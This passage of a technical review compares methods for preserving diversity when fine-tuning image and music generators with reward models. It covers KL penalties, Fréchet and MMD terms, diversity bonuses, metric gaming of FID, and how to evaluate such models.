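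A developer can get a whole curve from one fine-tuned model by changing how quickly $\gamma(t)$ falls. Generation then takes more compute, because most steps need a prediction from both models.

Among the models trained on PickScore, AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and variety on both generators. In a user study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people judged AIG's images to be more diverse and of higher quality than DRaFT's. The study used DRaFT without a KL penalty, so it does not show whether people would prefer AIG to DRaFT with a well-tuned one.

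The KL results also show why a baseline needs its own sweep. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL produced good images at a KL strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1.

#### Measuring spread without penalizing a shift

Developers fine-tune a model because they want its images to change, but FID increases even when the change is an improvement. Jena and colleagues therefore proposed a spectral distance, which compares only how widely two sets of images spread out. It takes the eigenvalues of each covariance matrix, which are the variances along the set's main directions, sorts them by size and adds up the squared differences:

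$$\text{Spectral distance} = \sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda_i')^2$$

Suppose the reference has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1.

| Generated outputs | Fréchet distance | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the reference | 0 | 0 |
| Same spread, mean shifted by 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Same mean, half the standard deviation of each feature | 1.25 | 9.56 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the collapsed model ahead of the shifted one, but the spectral distance reverses the order. The choice of distance also mattered in the experiments, where LoRA scaling was competitive with AIG on FID but had low recall and a higher spectral distance, especially on SDXL.

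The spectral distance doesn't detect harmful shifts either. A model that generated equally varied teapots instead of lighthouses could get a distance of zero, so developers also need to measure how well the images match their prompts.

Jena and colleagues trained each model for four hours and plotted reward against variety at the end of each run. Passaro and colleagues kept this kind of plot but used the first checkpoint that reached a target reward, which allows a fair comparison even when one run learns faster than another. The three seeds show how much the result depends on chance.

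### The RAM baseline

Passaro and colleagues added their distribution-level terms to RAM (Reinforce Adjoint Matching), which Bergmeister and colleagues introduced in 2026. RAM scores finished images and then trains the flow-matching model on noisy versions of them:

1. The model generates a group of images for each prompt, and each image gets an advantage $A$.
2. The program mixes each image with new random noise. The velocity that matches this mixture, $v_{\text{image}}$, is the noise minus the image.
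3. Training moves the model's own prediction, $v_\theta$, towards a target:

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_\theta + \beta\,(v_{\text{ref}} - v_\theta) + 100A\,(v_{\text{image}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained model's prediction, and $v_{\text{old}}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model in training. The $\beta$ term pulls the prediction back towards $v_{\text{ref}}$.

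The original RAM corresponds to $\beta = 1$. Passaro and colleagues also tried other values, so their baseline is the best result they could get from the KL penalty alone. Each distribution-level term changes only $A$, and all other training settings stay the same.

### How the experiment measures drift and diversity

The model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the training rewards measure success at specific tasks. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects with the right properties and positions, for prompts such as "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant". The text-rendering reward measures how accurately an image reproduces the requested words. Before fine-tuning, the model scores 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on text rendering.

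For each task, Passaro and colleagues chose 256 test prompts at random and generated 64 images per prompt. They did the same with DrawBench, a general set of prompts from outside the training task.

The measure of drift is FID, calculated separately for each prompt with 64 images from the pretrained model as the reference, then averaged across prompts. The measure of diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt.

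All models started from the same 64 noise samples, so an unchanged model would have a drift of zero. Once the images differ, the small sample inflates the distance, so RAM's drift of about 120 cannot be compared with a standard FID, such as the 34.26 of the ImageNet generator trained on ImageReward.

Passaro and colleagues treat two settings as tied if their means differ by no more than the larger of their standard deviations across seeds. This threshold is fairly low, so if two settings were identical and their results were normally distributed across seeds, one would still beat the other about one time in five.

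### Results on GenEval

At a GenEval score of 0.96, $\beta = 2$ was the only setting with KL alone that succeeded with every seed. Adding any of the three distribution-level terms at the same $\beta$ reduced drift and increased diversity. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Model | Drift, GenEval prompts | Diversity, GenEval prompts | Drift, DrawBench | Diversity, DrawBench |
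|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | 0.302 | – | 0.274 |
| RAM | 119.87 ± 2.03 | 0.174 ± 0.006 | 125.99 ± 3.89 | 0.213 ± 0.006 |
| RAM + Fréchet | 111.95 ± 4.11 | 0.193 ± 0.011 | 120.40 ± 4.05 | 0.223 ± 0.013 |
| RAM + MMD | 110.75 ± 3.04 | 0.196 ± 0.011 | 121.67 ± 6.05 | 0.221 ± 0.009 |
| RAM + DreamSim | 114.47 ± 0.31 | 0.225 ± 0.022 | 124.11 ± 3.88 | 0.240 ± 0.018 |

On the GenEval prompts, the improvements over RAM are between 1.7 and 3 times the larger standard deviation, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The evidence from DrawBench is weaker. MMD tied with RAM on both measures there, the Fréchet term improved only drift, and DreamSim improved only diversity.

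DreamSim preserved the most diversity, 29% more than RAM, but it had an advantage in this test. DreamSim combines several networks. Training used one and testing used another, but DreamSim's developers had fine-tuned both to match human judgments of similarity. The MMD term provides a more independent test because it uses no such network.

Even with the DreamSim term, the model had lost about a quarter of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with 42% for RAM alone. Some of this loss may be desirable, since the pretrained model often fails the GenEval check. Its images with the zebra on the wrong side add to its measured diversity, and a model that always put the zebra in the right place would lose that variation. Measuring diversity only among the pretrained model's images that pass the check would set a fairer target.

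Some drift also comes from learning the task, because the model must change its images to raise the score from 0.63 to 0.96. Comparing models at the same score reduces this problem, but two models can still correct the same mistakes by changing their images to different degrees.

#### How much the KL weight explains

More KL-only settings reached the lower target of 0.95, so the comparison at that target shows what tuning $\beta$ achieves without a distribution-level term. Training times are relative to RAM at $\beta = 1$.

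| Model | β | Drift | Diversity | Time to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 1 | 132.93 | 0.163 | 1.00 |
| RAM | 2 | 116.99 | 0.170 | 0.91 |
| RAM | 3 | 113.19 | 0.184 | 1.19 |
| RAM + Fréchet | 2 | 111.02 | 0.199 | 1.47 |
| RAM + MMD | 2 | 111.20 | 0.200 | 1.27 |
| RAM + DreamSim | 2 | 114.60 | 0.218 | 1.29 |

Raising RAM's $\beta$ from 1 to 3 lowered drift by about 20 and raised diversity by 0.021. The three distribution-level terms tied with this tuned baseline on drift but had higher diversity. MMD's diversity was 0.016 higher, and the gap would have been more than twice as large against the original RAM, with $\beta = 1$.

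The extra training time also depends on the baseline. RAM with MMD took about 7% longer than RAM at $\beta = 3$ to reach 0.95, but 40% longer than RAM at the same $\beta$ of 2. Most of the 40% came from extra steps, since each step took only 9% longer.

Passaro and colleagues say that the DreamSim term does not measurably slow learning. This claim fits the text-rendering results better than the GenEval results. On GenEval, RAM at $\beta = 2$ reached 0.95 after 130 to 160 steps, while the three runs with DreamSim needed 170 to 220.

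The comparison also included other published methods, with one checkpoint each. Flow-GRPO's drift was 114.32, almost the same as that of RAM with DreamSim. Its diversity was only 0.155, a difference that drift alone would not show.

### Results on text rendering

Text rendering gave a less uniform result at the target of 0.96. Times here are relative to RAM at $\beta = 2$.

| Model | β | Drift | Diversity | Time to reach 0.96 |
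|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | – | 0.258 | – |
| RAM | 2 | 219.07 | 0.128 | 1.00 |
| RAM | 4 | 138.04 | 0.185 | 1.85 |
| RAM | 5 | 136.78 | 0.192 | 2.05 |
| RAM + Fréchet | 4 | 121.46 | 0.213 | 2.70 |
| RAM + MMD | 4 | 124.87 | 0.197 | 2.50 |
| RAM + DreamSim | 5 | 136.13 | 0.224 | 2.08 |

The Fréchet term reduced drift and increased diversity compared with RAM at $\beta = 5$. MMD reduced drift but only matched RAM's diversity. DreamSim matched RAM's drift and increased diversity by 17%, with almost no extra training time. The model with DreamSim lost about 13% of the pretrained model's diversity, a smaller loss than on GenEval.

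The low drift of the Fréchet and MMD models looks less impressive beside RAM at $\beta = 6$, which had an average drift of 121.69, practically the same as with the Fréchet term, and a diversity of 0.192. Passaro and colleagues excluded this setting because only two of its three seeds reached the target of 0.96. The average drift includes the third seed, measured at its highest score.

A stronger KL penalty can therefore reduce drift about as much as either term, but less reliably if the model also has to reach 0.96. The Fréchet term still had a clear advantage in diversity, while MMD's main advantage over the stronger penalty was that all three of its seeds succeeded.

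### Using the method with preference scores

GenEval and text rendering suit this kind of comparison because their scores have a clear meaning. A model that scores 0.96 on GenEval almost always generates what the prompt describes. HPSv2 and PickScore have no natural target score, and two models may reach the same score in different ways, one by making better pictures and the other by adding a glossy texture that the preference model rewards.

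The experiments with GenEval and text rendering therefore do not show how well the three terms would limit reward hacking of a preference model. Jena and colleagues trained on preference scores but tested a KL penalty, LoRA scaling and AIG rather than a distribution-level reward.

A developer who trains on a preference score can still use the method by comparing runs at several reward levels, up to the highest level that every baseline seed reaches. If one training method is better only at the highest level, the choice depends on whether the last gain in score is worth having. People can help decide this by comparing several images per prompt from each selected checkpoint, without knowing which model made them.

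## Whether a lower distance means better samples

Adding a Fréchet distance to a preference score assumes that a lower distance means better or more varied samples. But the distance is an indirect measure, because it compares only the means and covariances of features from a chosen network. A generator can lower it by fixing faults that people notice, or by changing details that affect the features without improving the images. Training on the distance alone shows most clearly what it rewards.

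### Training an image generator on FID alone

Li and colleagues trained SiT-XL/2 on FID, with no preference score and no KL penalty. FID fell by 30.5% in 450 steps. The Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features, which played no part in training, fell by 28.5%. They also calculated several other measures for the same model:

| Measure | Before | After | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 8.30 | 5.77 | Lower |
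| DINOv2 distance | 230.39 | 164.88 | Lower |
| KID | 0.0043 | 0.0020 | Lower |
| Precision | 0.698 | 0.729 | Higher |
| Density | 0.767 | 0.859 | Higher |
| Recall | 0.753 | 0.726 | Higher |
| Coverage | 0.870 | 0.895 | Higher |

Density resembles precision but weights generated images more heavily in regions where real photographs are common. Coverage is the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image nearby.

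Only recall got worse, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model lost variety. Recall measures the share of real photographs that fall within regions around the generated images. A few strange images far from the rest can create very large regions that include many real photographs, so training that removes those images lowers recall. Coverage avoids this problem by using regions around the real photographs.

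The DINOv2 distance is the strongest evidence in the table, because KID uses the same Inception features as FID. Li and colleagues show sample images but report no human ratings.

Rejection sampling, a simpler method that trains the model only on the samples with the highest rewards, achieved part of the improvement. After 120 steps, FID was 6.98 and the DINOv2 distance was 183.75. Reinforcement learning from that point brought no further gain, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

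Rejection sampling improved the DINOv2 distance more than FID (20% compared with 16%), while the longer reinforcement learning run improved FID slightly more than the DINOv2 distance. This could be an early sign that the model was adapting to Inception features, but two runs are too few to tell.

#### Settings chosen by FID

Li and colleagues also used FID to choose their training settings, including subset and pool sizes. Normalizing advantages over the whole batch led to faster learning than normalizing them within groups. Training on the best 25% of samples worked better than training on all of them, or on the best and worst 25% together.

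The poor result with a pool of 7,500 images was probably due to chance, because a pool of 10,000 did better. These comparisons show which settings lower FID, but people looking at the images might have chosen different settings.

### Samplers, step counts and guidance

To save time, Li and colleagues used 50 denoising steps during training and 250 in the final test. The table shows FID at different points in training. The first FID column is the closest to the training reward because both used 5,000 images and 50 denoising steps.

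| Training step | 5,000 images, 50 denoising steps | 50,000 images, 50 denoising steps | 50,000 images, 250 denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.92 | 13.78 | 8.86 |
| 50 | 14.80 | 8.34 | 6.56 |
| 100 | 13.55 | 7.57 | 7.12 |
| 250 | 13.30 | 7.73 | 6.81 |
| 400 | 13.60 | 7.79 | 6.23 |
| 450 | 14.15 | 7.93 | 5.77 |
| 500 | 14.50 | 8.24 | 6.04 |

The training measure, which used 50 denoising steps, was lowest at training step 250 and then got worse, while FID with 250 denoising steps improved for another 200 training steps. Stopping at training step 250 would have given a final FID of 6.81 instead of 5.77. Li and colleagues describe this as adaptation to the 50-step schedule. The figures do not fit that description well, because after training step 250 the model got worse with 50 denoising steps and better with 250.

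FID with 250 denoising steps also rose by about half a point between training steps 50 and 100, so choosing the best of several checkpoints probably makes the result look a little better than a typical checkpoint would. The untrained model's FID is 8.86 in this table and 8.30 in the main results, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

#### Stochastic and deterministic sampling

Li and colleagues trained with a stochastic sampler, as in Flow-GRPO, but developers usually generate images with a deterministic one because it is faster. The two samplers produce the same distribution of images only if the network's predictions are exact and the steps are very small.

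With 250 steps for each sampler, FID improved steadily during fine-tuning when the samples came from the stochastic sampler but hardly changed when they came from the deterministic one. The fall to 5.77 therefore seems to depend on stochastic sampling, and a developer who trained this way and then switched to the deterministic sampler could lose most of the benefit.

Their other method, which learns only how to combine eight saved versions of a generator, avoids the mismatch because it can use the deterministic sampler throughout. They tested it on two sizes of EDM2, a diffusion model that generates ImageNet pictures at 512 × 512 pixels. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smaller model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the larger one.

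The starting values came from an extensive search for good combinations, so there was less room for improvement than with SiT. Even so, a change of 0.05 is small, and Li and colleagues report only FID for the merged models.

#### What guidance achieves without training

Li and colleagues do not mention classifier-free guidance, and their SiT baseline almost certainly did not use it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports an FID of 2.12 for the pretrained SiT-XL/2 with guidance, far below the 5.77 that Li and colleagues reached by fine-tuning. The guided model's DINOv2 distance was also lower, at 111.86 compared with 164.88, although the two papers may prepare their images differently.

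The experiment therefore shows that FID can improve a model that performs poorly without guidance, but not that it can improve on the guided model most developers would use. As with LlamaGen, the gain could be much smaller with guidance on.

Fine-tuning may still be the better choice where computation or variety matters. The guided SiT had a recall of 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the fine-tuned model. If the two papers calculate recall in the same way, fine-tuning lowered FID with a much smaller loss of variety. Testing the fine-tuned model at several guidance scales would show whether guidance and fine-tuning work well together.

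### Distance and quality in generated music

Bai and colleagues compared each of their fine-tuned music models with the original, which they had trained on 3,600 hours of licensed recordings. They used 2,185 prompts and gave both models the same initial noise.

The table covers four models trained on set-level Fréchet distances. As before, the distance columns give the share of 40-song subsets in which the fine-tuned model was closer to the reference. The quality column gives the share of prompts for which the fine-tuned model had the higher predicted aesthetic score.

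| Training reference and features | Closer to training reference | Closer to licensed recordings, CLAP | Closer to licensed recordings, compression network | Higher predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed recordings, compression network | 70.5% | 1.0% | 70.5% | 51.4% |
| Licensed recordings, CLAP | 73.6% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 58.3% |
| Captions of the recordings, CLAP | 85.4% | 2.1% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
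| Captions written by a language model, CLAP | 99.8% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 64.6% |

In these experiments, moving closer to real music was neither necessary nor sufficient for higher predicted quality. With features from the compression network, training brought the generated music closer to the recordings but hardly changed its predicted quality. With captions written by a language model, the music moved away from the recordings in both feature spaces, yet its predicted quality improved.

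Some of the changes behind these percentages were small. The model trained on the language model's captions was closer to them in 99.8% of subsets, but its average distance fell only from 0.832 to 0.786. For the model trained on recordings with CLAP features, the distance fell from 0.214 to 0.207.

#### The listening test

Bai and colleagues also asked 21 people to compare pairs of five-second clips, one from the original model and one from a fine-tuned model. Each person judged 20 pairs for each of two fine-tuned models. Listeners preferred the model trained on predicted aesthetic quality over the original 60.2% of the time, and the model trained on a Fréchet distance over the original 61.0% of the time.

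The paper reports the Fréchet model's win rate as 60.95% in the abstract and 61.2% in the introduction. With 420 votes, these figures correspond to 256 and 257 wins, a difference of one vote. If the votes are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 66%, so listeners probably did prefer the fine-tuned model.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the model trained on predicted quality did slightly worse because it overfitted to the quality predictor. The two models differed by only three wins, far too few to support this explanation.

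The listening test also does not show that a set-level distance improves music, because the Fréchet model in the test was trained on per-song distance, a sample-level reward. As in the LlamaGen study, people judged one pair at a time, so their votes do not measure variety across outputs.

### Lowering FID without improving the images

FID's sensitivity to ImageNet's classes lets a developer lower it by changing only the mix of images. Suppose half the people in a reference set of portraits wear hats, but only 30% of the people in the generated portraits do. If a feature is 1 for a portrait with a hat and 0 for one without, its Fréchet distance is:

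$$(0.5 - 0.3)^2 + (0.5 - 0.458)^2 \approx 0.042$$

Suppose the distance measures only the difference in the share of portraits with hats, and a model generates too few of them. A developer could reduce the distance to zero by generating extra portraits and keeping more of those with hats. The share of hats would then be right, but none of the faces would look better.

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) lowered FID while making the images visibly worse. They left pMF-B, a one-step image generator, unchanged and learned one noise pattern to add to all its images, adjusting the pattern only to reduce FID. The pattern added visible grain, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56.

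#### Training directly on a Fréchet loss

The same problem can arise when developers train the generator itself. A direct Fréchet loss uses the gradient of the distance, which indicates how to change each pixel to reduce that distance. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* made this loss practical by keeping running statistics over many batches while calculating gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images. This lowered pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas training without the running statistics raised it to 3.84.

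The table shows how training on different features affected pMF-B. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as real validation images are. The average covers six networks, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Features used in training | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
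| Inception, with outdated statistics | 1.22 | 9.49 | 33.92 | 17.67 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

The SigLIP2 network is trained on images and text, and MAE is trained to fill in missing parts of images. Training on Inception features improved the result with all six networks, but FID fell by 76%, the DINOv2 distance by 26% and the CLIP distance by 10%. The two distances that Li and colleagues measured fell by nearly equal percentages, which suggests that their model relied less on peculiarities of the Inception features.

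The run with outdated statistics shows that checking DINOv2 alone is not enough. Its running statistics covered 500,000 images, many from much older versions of the generator. FID and the DINOv2 distance improved, but the CLIP distance rose by 46%, and the average ratio was worse than before training. Li and colleagues checked DINOv2 but not CLIP, so their result could have had a similar problem.

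Training on SigLIP2 instead more than doubled FID but cut the average ratio by more than half. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, generators trained on newer features such as SigLIP2 produced better-formed objects than the one trained on Inception, despite their higher FIDs.

The paper also includes a stress test in which the model was trained at 100 times the usual learning rate to optimize both FID and the Inception Score. The resulting images had clear artefacts and unnatural colours. Their FID was 2.09, better than the pretrained model's 3.31, and their Inception Score was 660, compared with 232 for real validation images. The average ratio rose to 50.66, so the other networks did detect the damage.

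The stress test used extreme settings, but Gao and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect in more ordinary training. When they trained JiT-B, another image generator, on Inception features, its Inception distance fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while its CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking".

Training JiT-B on Inception features lowered its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened its average ratio from 15.65 to 22.48. The original model used 50 denoising steps with guidance, while the trained model generated each image in one step, so some of the increase in the ratio may come from using fewer steps.

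A Fréchet loss can also reduce visible artefacts. *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025) trains a generator to add defects such as cracks to pictures of roads. Adding an FID loss lowered FID from 37.04 to 32.68 and made the artefacts around the edges of the defects less obvious.

#### What people preferred

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* also tested its models with 17 people, who cast 2,929 votes. They compared pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same ImageNet class, and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity. For all three types of generator in the study, people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original.

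These models were fine-tuned with SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, so the votes support using several networks rather than FID alone. The voters judged only fidelity, although the grids would have let them compare variety too.

People preferred real photographs to images from pMF-H, the best generator in the study, even though pMF-H's FID of 0.77 was lower than the photographs' FID.

#### Whether the same happens with rewards

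Gao and colleagues used gradients to find their noise pattern, and the direct Fréchet losses also use gradients. Reinforcement learning uses only the rewards of finished images, so it would be unlikely to find a precise noise pattern by chance.

Rewarding a lower FID can strengthen an artefact that some of the generator's images already contain. If grainier images lower FID, they receive higher rewards and the generator makes more of them. The training runs by Li and colleagues and by Baran and colleagues lasted only 450 and 600 steps, so they do not show what much longer optimization would do.

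A preference score can discourage such artefacts only if it detects them. HPSv2 did little better than chance in Hong and colleagues' test, so combining it with FID could leave many structural errors unpenalized.

### Updating the features during training

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent Fréchet hacking by training one of the feature networks along with the generator. In each round, they update the generator to reduce the distance between real and generated images, then update the network to increase it. The network can therefore detect faults that the fixed networks miss.

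The network could also increase the distance without detecting any new fault, because multiplying all its features by 10 would multiply the Fréchet distance by 100. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction. Without this step, the images deteriorated badly and FID rose to 10.69.

The table compares versions of JiT-B that all trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. The last column averages the ratios for the three networks that no version used in training.

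| Training method | FID | Average ratio, six networks | Average ratio, three unused networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| Fixed networks, longer training | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| An extra fixed Inception network | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| An extra Inception network that keeps training | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

Longer training with fixed networks made the results worse, but FID also rose, so Fréchet hacking was not the cause. Adding a second Inception network helped only when that network kept changing, so the improvement did not come just from giving Inception more weight.

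The benefit depends on the generator. For the larger pMF-H, the average for the unused networks fell only from 2.69 to 2.50. All these values are well above 1, so the networks can still distinguish generated images from real ones.

Gao and colleagues tested this method with a direct Fréchet loss, not with reinforcement learning. Using it for rewards would be harder, because the program would have to recalculate the features in its stored pool or moving average whenever the network changed.

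### A checklist for testing a model

Developers can use the following checks on any model trained with a distribution-level term:

1. Measure the distance with several networks that played no part in training, including one trained on images alone and one trained on images and text. Compare the percentage changes. A fall of 76% with the training features and 10% with others suggests that much of the gain is specific to the training features. Keep at least one network out of the choice of checkpoint as well.

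2. Measure variety for each prompt or class separately. One option is the average DreamSim distance between images from the same prompt, with the pretrained model's value as a baseline. The balanced pool that Li and colleagues used keeps the number of images per class constant, but it does not guarantee variety within a class.

3. Look for copied training images. For each generated image, find the nearest training image in a feature space such as DINOv2's. Do the same for real images that the generator never trained on. If the generated images are usually closer to the training set, inspect the closest pairs by eye. FID cannot detect copying, because a generator that reproduced the whole training set would have an FID of 0 against it.

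4. Use the sampler that users will get, with the same number of steps and the same guidance scale. Test the pretrained model at its own best guidance scale too, so that the comparison shows what training adds.

5. Ask people to compare single images for quality and grids of images from the same prompt for variety. About 400 independent votes give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Include a model trained on the preference score alone, which the LlamaGen study left out, so that the votes show the effect of the distribution-level term.

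## Other ways to preserve variety

A distribution-level reward works only if its reference set suits the task and its features are sensitive to the faults that matter. To preserve variety, developers can also reward unusual outputs, change the KL penalty, build distribution matching into the training loss, or mix the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one when generating images. Several of these methods can be combined with a distribution-level reward.

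### Bonuses for unusual outputs

The simplest alternative rewards an image for differing from the others made from the same prompt. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) introduced DRIFT, which does this with DreamSim distances. Apart from scaling and clipping, its reward is the same as the DreamSim term Passaro and colleagues tested.

When *Beyond the Dirac Delta* used PickScore to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT had 36% higher DreamSim diversity and 17% higher recall than the other reinforcement learning methods on average. Its reward was also higher, so its greater variety did not come just from learning less. The averages weight every method equally, so one badly collapsed method can considerably increase DRIFT's average advantage. Some methods did better than DRIFT on some diversity measures.

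*DiverseGRPO* (2025) sorts the images into clusters first. The program measures how different each pair of images looks, groups similar images and gives a larger bonus to images in smaller clusters. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the total reward as:

$$r_i + \frac{\lambda}{|C_i|}$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of images in the cluster. An image in a cluster of four gets a bonus of $\lambda/4$, and an image on its own gets $\lambda$.

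The last step uses k-means, which normally returns as many clusters as the developer asks for. If that number is fixed, k-means will split even nearly identical images into clusters, and the bonuses will reward trivial differences.

#### Why strange outputs can earn a bonus

Suppose a group of images generated for the prompt "a lighthouse" contains four similar photographs, one painting and one meaningless coloured pattern. The preference model scores the photographs and the painting 0.9 each and the pattern 0.1. Any two photographs are a distance of 0.1 apart, and any two images of different kinds are 0.6 apart.

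| Method | Advantage of each photograph | Painting | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | +0.45 | +0.45 | −2.24 |
| Average-distance bonus, standardized, weight 2 | −0.97 | +3.28 | +0.59 |
| Cluster bonus, λ = 2 | −0.65 | +2.00 | +0.59 |
| GARDO | +0.04 | +0.27 | −2.24 |

Both bonuses make the pattern more likely and the photographs less likely. The pattern and the painting are equally far from the photographs, so they get the same bonus.

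A smaller weight would prevent this, because the pattern's advantage stays negative below a weight of about 1.6 for the average distance or 1.3 for the clusters. But the safe limit depends on the scores and the other images in the group, so a weight that is safe for one prompt may be too large for another. The entropy bonus in the LlamaGen recipe has a similar weakness, because it encourages randomness whether or not the results are useful.

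#### How GARDO limits the bonus

When an image's advantage is positive, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) multiplies it by the image's distance from the most similar other image in the group, instead of adding a bonus. It compares images using features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

The painting in the example therefore gets 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.27, which is six times what a photograph gets. The pattern keeps its full negative advantage, no matter how unusual it is.

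The formula shrinks a positive advantage when the distance is below 1, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying the advantages of diverse images. The painting's advantage therefore shrinks less than the photographs' do. Negative advantages keep their full size, so training pushes the model away from bad images more strongly than it pulls the model towards good ones.

GARDO does not help kinds of image that score below the group's average. If the painting had scored 0.7, just below the average of 0.73, it would have received no help. GARDO therefore suits pass/fail rewards, where every correct image in a mixed group has a positive advantage. It is less suitable when a preference model consistently scores photographs above sketches.

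Measuring only the distance to the nearest image can also fail to reward rare kinds of images. If a group contained two nearly identical paintings and twenty varied photographs, the paintings would get almost no advantage because each would be so close to the other.

#### Penalizing only the suspicious images

An image can also be strange and still get a high preference score. To catch such images, GARDO compares the training score with two other scores, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch on the training score but only 40% and 50% on the other two. The other two average 45%, so the image's uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the total.

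This check fails when all three scores share the same error. ImageReward, for example, often failed to penalize artefacts in Hong and colleagues' test.

GARDO also replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model after at most 100 training steps, so that the penalty does not hold back learning. But replacing the reference model repeatedly weakens the penalty. If training reached the ideal distribution each time, ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ would give the same result as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. In the lighthouse example, photographs would rise from 50% to 58% after the first round and to 92% after the tenth.

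Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that a reference that follows the model being trained too closely lets that model drift gradually. They add a second penalty that always uses the original pretrained model as its reference.

#### Results with GARDO

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. They measured diversity as the average DINOv3 distance between images from the same prompt. They did not use HPSv3, a newer preference model, in training.

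| Model | GenEval | Diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 15.60 | 6.73 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 21.73 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity multiplier | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |

The two versions of GARDO reached the same GenEval score, so the comparison is fair. The multiplier raised diversity above the pretrained model's level. However, training and testing both used DINOv3 features, so part of the increase may be specific to those features.

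The result also depends on the training method. With DiffusionNFT instead of GRPO, GARDO raised diversity from 11.78 to 14.57, which is still a third below the pretrained model's.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual KL penalty, which averages over the fine-tuned model's own samples, is called reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference's samples instead:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]$$

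The reference model's samples include kinds of image that the fine-tuned model no longer makes. If the lighthouse model makes only photographs, its reverse KL is 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because paintings and sketches have zero probability.

With a forward KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal share of each kind is:

$$p^\star(x) = \frac{\beta\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\mu - r(x)}$$

The number $\mu$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the shares add up to 1. The table compares the two penalties for the lighthouse model.

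| Penalty | β | Photographs | Paintings | Sketches | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 92% | 7.5% | 0.25% | 0.98 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 85% | 12% | 3.6% | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, same reward as forward | 0.175 | 82% | 16% | 1.9% | 0.96 |

At the same $\beta$, forward KL preserves about 14 times as many sketches, partly because it reaches a lower reward. At equal reward, it preserves almost twice as many sketches but fewer paintings, so it mainly protects the lowest-scoring kinds of image.

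The difference is much larger when the penalty is weak. With $\beta = 0.01$, about one image in 250 is still a sketch under forward KL, while under reverse KL sketches are too rare to ever see.

Forward KL penalises new artefacts less than reverse KL does. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives 20% of its images a glossy texture that the pretrained model produces once in a million images, while all other images keep their relative proportions. The reverse KL is then about 2.26 and the forward KL about 0.22. A developer worried about both lost variety and artefacts could therefore use both penalties.

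#### Training on reference samples

Minimizing forward KL makes the reference samples as probable as possible under the generator. A generator's ordinary training loss does roughly this, so a developer can add the forward KL penalty by including batches of ordinary training, without a feature network. Zhang and colleagues' alternating recipe already included such updates on real images.

DDRL (Ye et al., 2025), which *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* covers, uses a forward KL term on either real data or samples from the pretrained model. Choosing between them involves the same trade-off as choosing a reference set for a distribution-level term. In addition, most captions in real data come with only one image, which gives little information about how much images for the same prompt should vary, whereas the pretrained model can generate many images for each prompt.

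*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) compared the two penalties on six simulated control tasks, such as opening a door or walking, and found that forward KL worked better. The comparison measured how well the models performed the tasks, so it does not show how much variety an image generator would keep.

### Distribution matching as the training loss

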